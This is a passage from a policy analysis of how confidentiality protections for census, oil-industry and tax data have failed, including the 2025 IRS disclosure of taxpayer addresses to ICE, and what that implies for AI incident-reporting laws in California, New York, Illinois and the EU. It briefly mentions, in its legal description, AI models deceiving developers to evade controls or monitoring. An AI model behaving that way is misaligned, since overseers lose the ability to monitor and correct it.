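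The second use began on August 4, 1943, when the treasury secretary, on behalf of the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau complied within seven days. It handed over 79 names, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported. The official reason was a threat to President Roosevelt, but the threat was 17 months old and the man said to have made it was in hospital with schizophrenia, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Seltzer reasonably thought the speed of the reply suggested a well-established routine, but he and Anderson found no record of the bureau releasing Japanese Americans' names anywhere else. They also could not establish whether the Secret Service had monitored anyone on the list.

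Companies lost their protection under the same provision. Anderson and Seltzer found nine cases between August 1942 and November 1945 in which the Commerce Department released confidential business information or agreed to do so. Five involved mailing lists, including one the Treasury wanted so it could send war bond posters to shops. Others involved production figures for individual plants. The true number was probably much higher, because letters from a budget official list 31 requests from three agencies in about three months of 1942.

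Businesses seem to have accepted these disclosures, which mostly served wartime planning and purchasing. This suggests companies care more about whether an agency will use their data against them than about whether it sees the data. An AI developer might likewise tolerate a report going to the officials who protect power grids, as long as it did not also go to prosecutors.

The provision expired in March 1947, and the old rules came back into force. Later that year the Munitions Board, a military procurement body, asked for confidential returns from the census of manufactures. After long negotiations the departments agreed that the bureau would release a company's figures only if the company consented.

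In the reporting model, the wall had the same chance of failing every year. The war suggests that the risk is low in quiet years and jumps in an emergency, when officials would also most want to read a developer's old reports about dangerous models. That strengthens the case for deleting reports early.

### Another law that allowed sharing

In December 1942 Congress passed the Federal Reports Act to spare businesses from answering the same questions for several agencies. The act let one agency give confidential information to another that had the authority, backed by criminal penalties, to collect it. Statisticians thought this covered only sharing among statistical agencies, but the Justice Department and the FTC thought their powers to demand documents in investigations qualified them too.

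The dispute came to a head over oil. After Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the US government organised the big oil companies to redirect supplies to Europe. Petrol prices rose in January 1957, and Congress accused the administration of failing to protect consumers. In February, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the Interior Department for all of its petroleum files, including those of the Bureau of Mines, which collected statistics from oil companies.

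Companies answered the bureau's surveys voluntarily. If a company ticked a box withholding permission to disclose its data, the Interior Department promised to share the data only with defence agencies. Marling Ankeny, the bureau's director, warned that companies would stop answering if the promise did not apply to the Justice Department. Interior at first backed Ankeny and refused the Justice Department access. Brownell asked again that August, and Interior's acting secretary agreed in September. Justice Department staff then read the files. The following spring they asked for copies of individual companies' returns, and Ankeny tried to delay providing them.

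Officials at the White House budget office, which oversaw federal statistics, concluded that they lacked clear power to stop the transfer. In November 1958 one of them, Peyton Stapp, proposed telling the parties that the office would "interpose no further objection" and writing a new policy against such disclosures. He also wanted the case kept quiet, because companies might stop answering any government survey if they learned about it. A grand jury had indicted 29 oil companies for price-fixing in May, but a judge acquitted them in February 1960. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the bureau's data figured in the trial.

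Keeping the breach secret probably protected response rates for a while, but it also left companies overestimating their protection. Officials who do not know how a wall failed are also less able to prevent the same failure. Stapp wrote that he knew of no earlier case, apparently unaware of what had happened under the 1942 law. In 1975 a senior statistical official told a professional meeting that he did not know of a single breach of confidentiality by federal statisticians.

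Oil companies also lost protection for their data. Prices rose after a heating-oil shortage in December 1989 and again during the Persian Gulf crisis, and the Justice Department began investigating possible price-fixing. It asked the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, for individual companies' data. The EIA refused, and the Justice Department closed its investigation without the data. The Justice Department then reconsidered whether the EIA could refuse, and in March 1991 it decided that the law required the EIA to give company data to any federal agency that requested it for official use, including law enforcement. Anderson and Seltzer do not record whether prosecutors then obtained the data.

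The EIA's case illustrated the "varying degrees of legal protection" that Congress mentioned when it passed CIPSEA in 2002. Before then, prosecutors could get a company's figures from the EIA but not from the Census Bureau. CIPSEA left out the kind of exception that had defeated the Bureau of Mines. But the EIA kept the 1991 decision on its website as its policy until 2005.

An AI reporting law could fail in the same way if it protected reports only in general terms. Other statutes already give investigators broad powers to demand documents, and a prosecutor could argue that one of them covers the reports. The drafters would need to specify which law takes precedence.

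### Copies outside the wall

The Census Bureau had stronger legal protection than the Bureau of Mines, so in the late 1950s FTC investigators looked for a way around it. Edwin Goldfield, then an assistant director of the Census Bureau, recalled turning them away when they asked for companies' returns. He suggested that they copy the census form, put the FTC's name on it and demand the same answers themselves.

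The investigators said that would not work. They trusted the census forms because companies had filled them out under a promise of confidentiality. If the commission asked the same questions, companies would be testifying against themselves and would answer less frankly. Goldfield remembered the investigators wanting to wave a form in court and say, "Here is what the company honestly reported against itself". He was speaking in 1991, more than 30 years later, and had always supported confidentiality. But in his account, even the investigators believed that confidentiality made companies more candid, and they wanted to breach it for that reason.

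The bureau had encouraged companies to keep copies of their forms, so the commission demanded the copies instead. The St. Regis Paper Company, which the commission was investigating over its acquisitions of other companies, refused to hand over its copies even when it faced a penalty of $100 a day. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether such copies were confidential, and the Supreme Court took the case.

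In December 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the commission in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*. The majority held that section 9 restricted only the secretary of commerce and the department's staff. The president and the bureau had also promised confidentiality, but their promises could not extend the statute. The court added that a company could not refuse to give the commission a fact merely because the company had already reported it to the census.

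According to the census form, St. Regis's report could not be used "for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". In his dissent in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*, Justice Black pointed out that the Census Bureau did none of those things. A promise that restricted only the bureau would therefore have been pointless, and a company could fairly have read it as covering the whole government.

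The justices' private papers suggest that confidentiality was not their main concern. Justice Tom Clark, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division and later served as attorney general, devoted seven of the eight pages of a memorandum to the company's obstruction of the investigation. Chief Justice Earl Warren thought the question "not so terribly important", partly because a company that wanted to thwart the commission could destroy its copies.

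In June 1961, while the case was pending, census director Richard Scammon told the Justice Department that the litigation had made companies suspicious. He said some of the largest had stopped supplying reports for a few of the bureau's basic statistics, and others were growing reluctant to answer voluntary surveys. Scammon had reason to stress the damage, because he was trying to persuade prosecutors to back off. But his own staff could count the missing reports, which makes his account some of the best evidence that a breach reduces disclosure by companies.

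At congressional hearings in July and August 1962, trade associations, businesses, economists and statisticians asked for protection of the copies. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, instead wanted Congress to open the original returns to antitrust enforcers. He said the administration of justice should not become a game of "blind man's buff" between departments of the same government. His objection is serious, because the wall does make some lawbreaking harder to prove. Congress sided with the businesses, and President Kennedy signed the amendment on October 15, 1962, ten months after the ruling.

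### National security exceptions

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress opened confidential records at the Department of Education, including those of its statistical agency, to certain terrorism investigations. Under section 508 of the PATRIOT Act, senior Justice Department officials could ask a judge, without notifying anyone else, to order the department to hand over records. Congress repealed the section in 2002 but put a similar power in a new education law the same year, around the time it passed CIPSEA. Students and schools that had answered earlier surveys had no say in the change.

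Another part of the act, section 215, was less specific. It let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things" relevant to certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. Read literally, that included census forms. The Commerce Department asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the section applied to census records.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (January 2010) concluded that section 215 of the PATRIOT Act did not override census confidentiality. Its main argument was that Congress must speak very clearly before officials may conclude that it has weakened that confidentiality. Section 215 did not mention the census, whereas section 508 named the education laws it overrode, so Congress evidently knew how to write an override when it wanted one. The FBI, which would have gained access,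 agreed that census records were off limits, but the Justice Department's National Security Division disagreed.

The opinion covers only census information held by the Commerce Department and leaves open whether the government could obtain the same information from someone else or by surveillance. It is also advice within the executive branch, which a later administration could reconsider. The Justice Department told Congress of its conclusion in March 2010, as the census was beginning, according to The Leadership Conference's *Justice Department Confirms Confidentiality of Census Information* (2010). The public could read the full reasoning only after EFF, a digital rights group, won a four-year lawsuit for it.

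The office had applied the same presumption before. In 1996 Congress forbade governments to restrict officials from sharing people's immigration status with the immigration service, "notwithstanding any other provisions" of law. Despite that wording, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Relationship Between Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996* (1999) concluded that the ban applied to restrictions imposed by officials and by state and local governments, but not to those Congress itself had enacted.

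A clear enough law can overcome the presumption. In 1973 the office advised that a records law met that standard and let the National Archives release census records after 50 years, although the bureau and the Archives had agreed on 72. Congress responded in 1978 by giving the 72-year agreement legal force.

### Tables that point to a group

A statistical agency can obey every confidentiality rule and still help officials find people. In 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security tables of Arab Americans by postal code and detailed ancestry, drawn from the 2000 census. The release became public in 2004 and caused an outcry. (Scientific American dates it to 2002 and quotes a bureau official who said the information was already public.)

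Homeland Security said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs. Anderson and Seltzer called this absurd, since the tables recorded ancestry in fine geographic detail. Their account contains no evidence that anyone used the tables to investigate people, but the wartime tables show why people took that fear seriously.

They propose the term "meso data" for tables about areas small enough that officials could use them to find and target a vulnerable group. Confidentiality law distinguishes only between individual records, which it protects, and totals, which it generally does not. A count of 40 residents of Japanese ancestry on one block is a total, but soldiers could use it to find those residents by searching the block. The problem would be worse for AI developers, because there are so few that a table of results by type of model could identify one company.

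### Why some walls held

The clearest comparison is from 1958, when the Justice Department was reading oil companies' returns at the Bureau of Mines for an antitrust case. It also wanted census reports for another antitrust case, *United States v. Bethlehem Steel*, but a federal court in New York refused to make the Commerce Department hand them over because Congress had not clearly authorised it. A statute covered the Census Bureau's returns by name, while the Bureau of Mines' returns were covered by a promise on the form and a general law with an exception.

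*Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) shows how strongly a specific statute can protect data. After the 1980 census found that Essex County, New Jersey, and Denver were losing people, both sued for the bureau's address lists to check their belief that it had wrongly recorded occupied homes as vacant. Their purpose was statistical, and a lower court had offered to swear the county's staff to secrecy. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against them. According to the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the census law kept the raw data out of both freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, whatever the reason for wanting it.

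St. Regis lost and the Census Bureau won under the same section 9 because the documents were held in different places. The statute covered the address lists, which were in the bureau's hands, but did not then cover the paper company's copies, which were in its own files. In both cases the court told the losing side to take its complaint to Congress.

General sharing laws have also not applied to one kind of safety report from companies. In 1980 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Federal Reports Act did not give other agencies access to confidential reports that manufacturers had to file under a federal motor vehicle safety law. It reasoned that companies might fear regulators and law enforcers even more than competitors, and would report less fully if those agencies could see their reports. The safety law had its own confidentiality clause, which was again decisive. The manufacturers'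 reports resemble AI capability reports more than census returns do, though the agency that received them was itself a regulator.

A specific statute is not enough to protect data if the people in charge of it want to give it away. Austin and Capt ran the same bureau under the same law, and Capt persuaded Congress to suspend that law. Ankeny resisted for more than a year before his superiors overruled him. Anderson and Seltzer therefore doubt that even CIPSEA would survive sustained pressure from a powerful attorney general, since the budget office's statisticians rank low in the hierarchy.

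They also find that once a dispute becomes public, Congress has usually been more protective of confidentiality than the executive branch or the courts. That helps respondents who can draw attention to a breach. Businesses got their file copies protected within a year of losing in court. The bureau did not apologise to Japanese Americans for the neighbourhood tables until 2000, and researchers did not prove until 2007 that it had also released names. Large AI developers have lobbyists and lawyers, so they would probably hear of a breach and could press for a fix. Employees and small companies that might also have something to report would be less able to do either.

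### Pressure since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos". The order requires agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, to share and consolidate records across agencies, and to remove internal guidance that hinders access or sharing. Its stated aim is to find waste, fraud and abuse.

The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it cannot authorise a use that section 9 or CIPSEA forbids. Agencies' own policies and promises are much easier to override, as the Bureau of Mines' were. Consolidation could go furthest inside the Commerce Department, since section 9 does not bar the department's other sworn staff from seeing census returns. If the records were held in a shared departmental system, outsiders would struggle to check whether officials were using them only for statistics.

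A 2026 proposal to collect people's legal status in the 2030 census would make answering riskier for respondents. A citizenship question does not distinguish lawful residents from people without papers, while a question about legal status could require people to admit they are deportable. Section 9 would still bar the department from passing the answer to immigration officers. But it might not stop the bureau from publishing counts for small areas, and a 2026 ban on statistical noise would remove one way of obscuring those counts.

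The order and the proposal endanger census answers mainly because a later decision could build on them, though neither is itself a breach. Immigration officials did not have to wait for such a decision to request tax records, because tax law already gave them a way to ask.

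## What happened when immigration enforcement sought tax records?

In August 2025 the IRS gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the last known addresses of 47,289 taxpayers. The IRS relied on section 6103(i)(2), the exception that lets criminal investigators obtain a taxpayer's address without going to a judge. Federal courts have since found that the transfer probably broke the law, but the first ruling came after ICE already had the addresses.

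### The Watergate law and the IRS's assurances

Congress wrote today's tax confidentiality rules in the Tax Reform Act of 1976, after Watergate and White House efforts to harass people on its "enemies list". Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, an appeals court opinion on the ICE agreement, traces the later history of the address exception. In 1978 Congress added that, for this exception, a taxpayer's identity does not count as information the taxpayer supplied. A Senate report gave the modest reason that officials had been unsure whether the IRS could include a name and address when it sent investigators other information, and investigators needed to know whose information it was.

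A 1982 conference report said a taxpayer's identity should keep its stronger protection unless investigators had also requested other information. But in a 1981 report, the Senate Armed Services Committee had assumed that officials could already use the exception to find men who had broken the draft law, much as the Wilson administration had used census answers.

For decades the IRS took the narrower view in public. In its 2012 reference guide and its 2025 staff manual, it said requests for addresses alone were invalid. In 1999 it said Congress would have to change the law before it could give information to the immigration service, and in 2017 it told The Washington Post that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE. The agency was less certain in some internal memoranda, one of which said either reading was defensible.

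The IRS also encouraged undocumented immigrants to file, and a record of paying tax helps with many green card applications. According to Brookings, about 3.8 million returns for 2022 included at least one Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN). Those returns reported about $14.4 billion in income tax after credits.

### The agreement of April 2025

In late February 2025, The New York Times reported that Homeland Security officials were pressing the IRS for the addresses of 700,000 immigrants. Immigrant groups sued on March 7. The two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on April 7, while the groups were asking a court to block any sharing.

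The memorandum was fairly strict. It covered people under criminal investigation for staying in the country after a final removal order. For each person, ICE had to supply the details that the exception already required, including a name and address, along with the date and case number of the removal order and the names of the staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. The IRS promised to check each request and return any that did not meet these requirements.

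According to a Brookings timeline, The New York Times reported that officials were resigning over the deal. The agencies went ahead with it and signed an implementation agreement on April 18. Resigning draws attention to a dispute but leaves the next decision to someone else.

On May 12 a district judge refused to block the memorandum. ICE had not yet sent its request, so the judge could assess only what the agencies had promised to do.

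### How the matching worked

In June, ICE sent the IRS a data file listing about 1.28 million people. On August 7, the IRS returned 47,289 addresses, or 3.7% of the number requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS found these addresses.

The IRS used two matching methods, one of which produced 42,695 of the addresses, or 90.3%. That method compared the first name, last name and taxpayer number in ICE's file with IRS records. If they matched, the IRS disclosed the person's last known address. The computer checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a postal code, and did not compare the address ICE had supplied with the one on file.

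An entry reading "Unknown Address" could therefore pass if it included a postal code. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses* reports that a district judge later said ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address.

ICE named the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026). The caucus filed briefs opposing the sharing of tax records, but the government itself told a judge that one ICE employee had received the roughly 47,000 responses. Government lawyers argued that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that began with a high-level look at agency data.

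With no judge involved, the written requirements are the main check on the exception. They also limit how often officials can use it, because meeting them takes time. Suppose an investigator needed half an hour per request to find the person's last address, confirm the removal order and write down why the IRS's address mattered. At that rate, 1.28 million requests would take 640,000 hours, or about 320 people working full time for a year. The exception had stayed narrow partly because using it properly was slow, and automated matching removed that limit without any change in the law.

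The exception also gave the weakest protection to addresses, which ICE wanted most. The 1978 Senate report had treated an address as identifying information, less sensitive than the rest of a taxpayer's file, but for someone facing deportation it is the most dangerous information in the file. Drafters of an AI reporting law could easily make the same mistake by protecting a developer's test results but treating the names of the company and its model as routine details, even though a regulator would know where to begin an investigation from those names alone.

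### The admission of error

At a hearing in October 2025, the government assured the appeals court that the IRS would not answer a request that lacked the taxpayer's name and address. On February 11, 2026, the government told the courts that the IRS had already answered such requests. The correction came in a declaration by Dottie Romo, the IRS's chief risk and control officer, which Shaw summarises in *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Error Admission Sparks Congressional, Legal Backlash*. Romo estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses for less than 5% of the 47,289 people, or fewer than about 2,400.

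The 5% figure, which the government has cited to present the problem as a processing error, counts only entries that were visibly defective. The IRS had not compared ICE's address with its own records for any of the 42,695 people it matched by taxpayer number, so it could not tell whether even the complete-looking addresses belonged to the right people.

The next day eight senators asked both agencies who was responsible, whether anyone had faced discipline, whether the agencies had told the people affected about the disclosure, and whether ICE had questioned, detained or deported any of them. House members asked the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration to investigate. At a hearing in March, the head of the IRS generally declined to answer questions about the disclosures, citing the litigation.

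### Why the court rulings differ

Three lawsuits challenged different parts of the arrangement.

| Case | What the court examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | The memorandum as written | On February 24, 2026, the D.C. Circuit declined to block it |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | The procedure the IRS actually used | A district judge blocked it on November 21, 2025; the D.C. Circuit upheld the order on September 8, 2026 |
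| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | ICE's use of addresses it already had, as well as the change of policy | A Massachusetts judge barred that use on February 5, 2026; the First Circuit heard the appeal on October 7 |

In *Centro*, the groups argued that the IRS could disclose an address only along with other information, but the D.C. Circuit found no such limit in the statute. The groups also thought it absurd to require ICE to supply an address to get one. The court replied that an investigator might have an old address and need the current one. It gave the IRS's earlier guidance little weight because the guidance was not legally binding and courts must interpret statutes for themselves. The IRS's assurances therefore gave no legal protection to immigrants who had relied on them. An AI office's published policy on how it would use developers' reports could give developers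 just as little protection.

Edwards stressed that the court was judging only the text of the agreement and that the law did not permit "freewheeling disclosure". The other case concerned what the IRS had done. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that at the May 2026 hearing the government's lawyer agreed that the implementation had not complied with section 6103, but called this an error rather than a policy. Judge Patricia Millett, who had also sat on the *Centro* panel, rejected that distinction.

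In September the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code, as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The procedure let ICE omit the taxpayer's address and did not restrict the information to people directly engaged in each investigation. The court could review the procedure, though not the memorandum, because the procedure departed from the memorandum's terms and so was a new agency decision. The judges called the government's complaint that the order hampered criminal investigations "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

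The two rulings are consistent. ICE may still ask for an address alone, and the IRS must provide it if the request meets every condition. The September ruling mainly requires ICE to do the work for each person again. It also upheld a requirement that the government give notice before further disclosures, under seal if necessary to protect an investigation.

ICE was not a defendant in that case, so the order stopped the IRS from sending more addresses but did not cover those ICE already held. Six months after the transfer, the Massachusetts judge, Indira Talwani, barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or using the information, and ordered ICE to give the ruling to the staff member whose computer held the data, according to FindLaw.

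*Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Talwani also found ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations separate from civil enforcement. The exception allows only criminal uses, while deportation is a civil process. An officer who learns an address in a criminal case is unlikely to forget it when deciding whom to deport. Groups supporting the plaintiffs also feared that Homeland Security would use the addresses to collect civil immigration fines, which they said already exceeded $84 billion. An AI office that both received warnings and enforced rules would have the same difficulty keeping the two separate, even if the law carefully described the permitted uses.

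In its appeal, the government argues that the plaintiffs have shown no real injury, partly because noncitizens must already give Homeland Security their current addresses. But that duty limits the harm from disclosure only for people who comply, and someone evading a removal order has a strong reason not to. The government also argues that upholding the Massachusetts order would put the First Circuit in conflict with *Centro*.

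At the October hearing, the First Circuit's judges repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the exception could let it target almost anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

### Did immigrants stop filing?

Some immigrants did stop filing, but the available figures do not show how many, or how much of the decline the disclosure caused.

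The most direct observations come from tax preparers. A bilingual firm in Wheaton, Maryland, lost more than 550 regular clients in 2026, about 15% of its customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026). KERO's *Tax Season 2026* (2026) reported that a preparer serving two California farming towns estimated a loss of about a third. Neither business was chosen at random, and reporters looking for a decline are more likely to find firms that had one.

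National figures don't help much either. *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports 51.5 million individual returns by February 28, down 2% from 52.4 million a year earlier. It does not count ITIN returns separately. Immigrants could have filed far fewer returns without changing the total much. More than two-thirds of the returns expected that season had also yet to arrive.

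Several other things changed at the same time. The Maryland firm's owner said some clients had been deported and others had moved away. ICE had made nearly 20,000 arrests in Maryland, Virginia and Washington since January 2025, almost five times as many as in President Biden's last full year in office. Congress had also changed the child tax credit to require that at least one parent have a Social Security number, which cost many immigrant families their refund. In the reporting model, people had less to gain from filing (b), more to lose from discovery (L) and more reason to expect a breach (q).

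Fear can reduce filing even when tax data stays confidential. In 2017, when the IRS was still saying it could not share data with ICE, tax services in the San Francisco Bay Area saw about 20% fewer ITIN filers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2017). That decline was larger than the one at the Maryland firm in 2026. The IRS could better estimate the effect of the disclosure by looking at ITIN filers without children in places where arrests had barely risen.

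Even an accurate count of returns would miss some of the ways immigrants responded. Accountants told reporters that they had helped immigrant business owners file through limited liability companies to shield their identities. Those owners still pay tax, but the IRS may learn less about them.

The largest published figure is a Yale Budget Lab forecast that the government will lose between $147 billion and $479 billion in revenue over ten years. The forecast combines the effects of lower migration, more deportations and immigrants leaving the formal economy, so it does not measure the revenue lost from data sharing alone.

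### Who enforces the penalties?

The criminal penalties for wilful disclosure matter only if someone brings a case. Federal prosecutors work for the Justice Department, which defended the data sharing in all three lawsuits. A later administration could prosecute if the time limit had not passed.

Taxpayers who learn of the disclosure can sue for damages themselves. If all 47,289 won the $1,000 minimum, the government would owe about $47 million, a small sum for a federal department. The government will find it harder to use a good-faith defence if it repeats the disclosure, because the D.C. Circuit warned in September that the IRS was "now on notice twice over" about the legal defects.

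The advance-notice requirement may be more useful than a heavier penalty, since a judge could have seen the defective requests before the addresses left the IRS. In an AI reporting law, Congress could similarly bar other agencies from seeing a developer's report until the developer had received notice and had time to object in court. It would be easy to notify a handful of companies, all of which have lawyers, but the law would need an exception for warnings too urgent to wait.

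## Who may use what AI labs report today?

Officials may use almost all of the information in AI developers' legally required reports against the companies that filed them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all keep the most sensitive reports from the public, but none bars enforcers from using a report in a case against the developer that filed it. Promises to limit how officials use reported information appear mainly in voluntary arrangements, and the White House has not published the most important American arrangement.

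The three state laws share most of their definitions. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use of a model inside the company, often before release.

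| | What developers report | Who receives it | Who else may get it | May officials use it against the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California (SB 53)** | Incidents within 15 days; internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | For incident reports: legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Yes |
| **New York (RAISE Act)** | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Any government body, at the office's discretion | Yes |
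| **Illinois (SB 315)** | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; redacted audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency; the attorney general also gets incident reports and audits | For incident reports: much the same list as California | Yes |
| **EU (AI Act and code of practice)** | Serious incidents; a report on each model | The European Commission's AI Office | National authorities; some foreign regulators | Yes |
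| **US executive order of June 2026** | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer early access to models | Federal agencies | Unpublished | The order calls for limits on use, but the terms are unpublished |

### California: a separate recipient but no wall

Developers in California report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts four events as critical safety incidents:

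- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to draw out such behaviour.

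A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute limits the term to certain causes, including a cyberattack that no human is supervising and help with a biological weapon.

The list does not include discovering that a model can do something dangerous. A large developer that releases such a model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which anyone can read and use. If the developer does not release the model, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, the state will normally learn of the danger only through the internal-use summary, which the developer writes and sends every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

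The law also requires a summary only of assessments the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that such a duty encourages companies to skip assessments, or to do them less rigorously, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The provision granting that power does not mention internal-use summaries, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

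Nothing in the act bars the attorney general from using any of this. The clause on passing reports along implies that the attorney general will hold some of them, and only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A violation can be a failure to report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework. An honest incident report could therefore prove a violation, for example by disclosing that a model evaded monitoring because staff had switched off a safeguard promised in the framework.

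The act also gives reports no evidentiary privilege, so a private plaintiff could ask a court to order the developer to hand one over. Its closing provisions preserve all rights and remedies under other laws.

Internal-use summaries have somewhat better protection. A developer could argue that the legislature left them out of the sharing power because it did not want them shared. But the need-to-know rule limits access rather than use, and a state lawyer might reply that enforcing the act counts as a need to know.

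California's legislature did consider who should receive the reports. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that an August 2025 draft would have had the attorney general run the reporting system and review the reports. The final act gave those jobs to the Office of Emergency Services. Aviation reporting similarly moved from the FAA to NASA, but a regulation also bars the FAA from using reports submitted to NASA, and California has no equivalent rule.

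According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower penalty gives developers less reason to report. In the reporting model's example, cutting the penalty for concealment from $20 million to $1 million reduces the benefits of reporting from 5 to 1.2. That is less than the 2 that the developer loses to publicity and rivals whenever it reports, so it would not report even behind a perfect wall. A real developer would fear the scandal of being caught as well as the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act's penalties apply only to large ones.

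Whistleblowers and outside scrutiny make up for some of this. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, which makes concealed findings more likely to surface. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. A company that has to follow its own framework can avoid such accusations by promising less in it.

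### New York and Illinois: closer to the attorney general

During negotiations, New York also changed the recipient of its reports from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). That office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

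New York's office can share more than its Californian counterpart. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets it send incident reports and internal-use summaries to any other government body, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. The office may consider trade secrets and cybersecurity when sharing them, while California's officials are required to do so.

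New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new AI enforcement unit in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and assist investigators elsewhere in her office. The act puts no limit on what those investigators may do with a forwarded report, so they could use a warning about a model in an unrelated case against its developer. Penalties under the act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

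New York's confidentiality rule may also have a gap. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* exempts internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421 from freedom-of-information requests, but section 1422 contains the duty to submit them. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, and the general exemption for trade secrets would cover much of the content anyway. A cautious company might still write a vaguer summary until the legislature corrected the text.

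Illinois does not keep incident reports separate from enforcement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who alone can sue over it. Any penalties go into one of the attorney general's own funds, which gives the office a small financial interest in the cases it brings.

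From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the act's requirements, and the company must send a copy to the attorney general. The company may first redact the copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may not remove a finding just because it is embarrassing, but an official who sees only the redacted copy will find it hard to check whether the company has done so.

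In Illinois, developers send internal-use summaries only to the emergency management agency. The power to pass reports to the federal government, the governor and other bodies covers only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena call such limits confusing, because the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security, and a state emergency agency can do little with it.

Their objection shows what happens when a law restricts access but not use. An Illinois official who reads in a summary that a model can attack power grids has no clear authority to warn the federal agencies that could respond. Yet the act does not forbid the state to use the same summary against the developer. A use restriction would let officials share the summary with people who can reduce the danger, but bar its use in penalty cases.

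Wider sharing without such a restriction makes reporting riskier. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The platform would keep the reports secure, but each state that joined would add another attorney general who might act on them. Other states' laws may also lack the restriction, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core priorities.

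### The European Union: one office for both jobs

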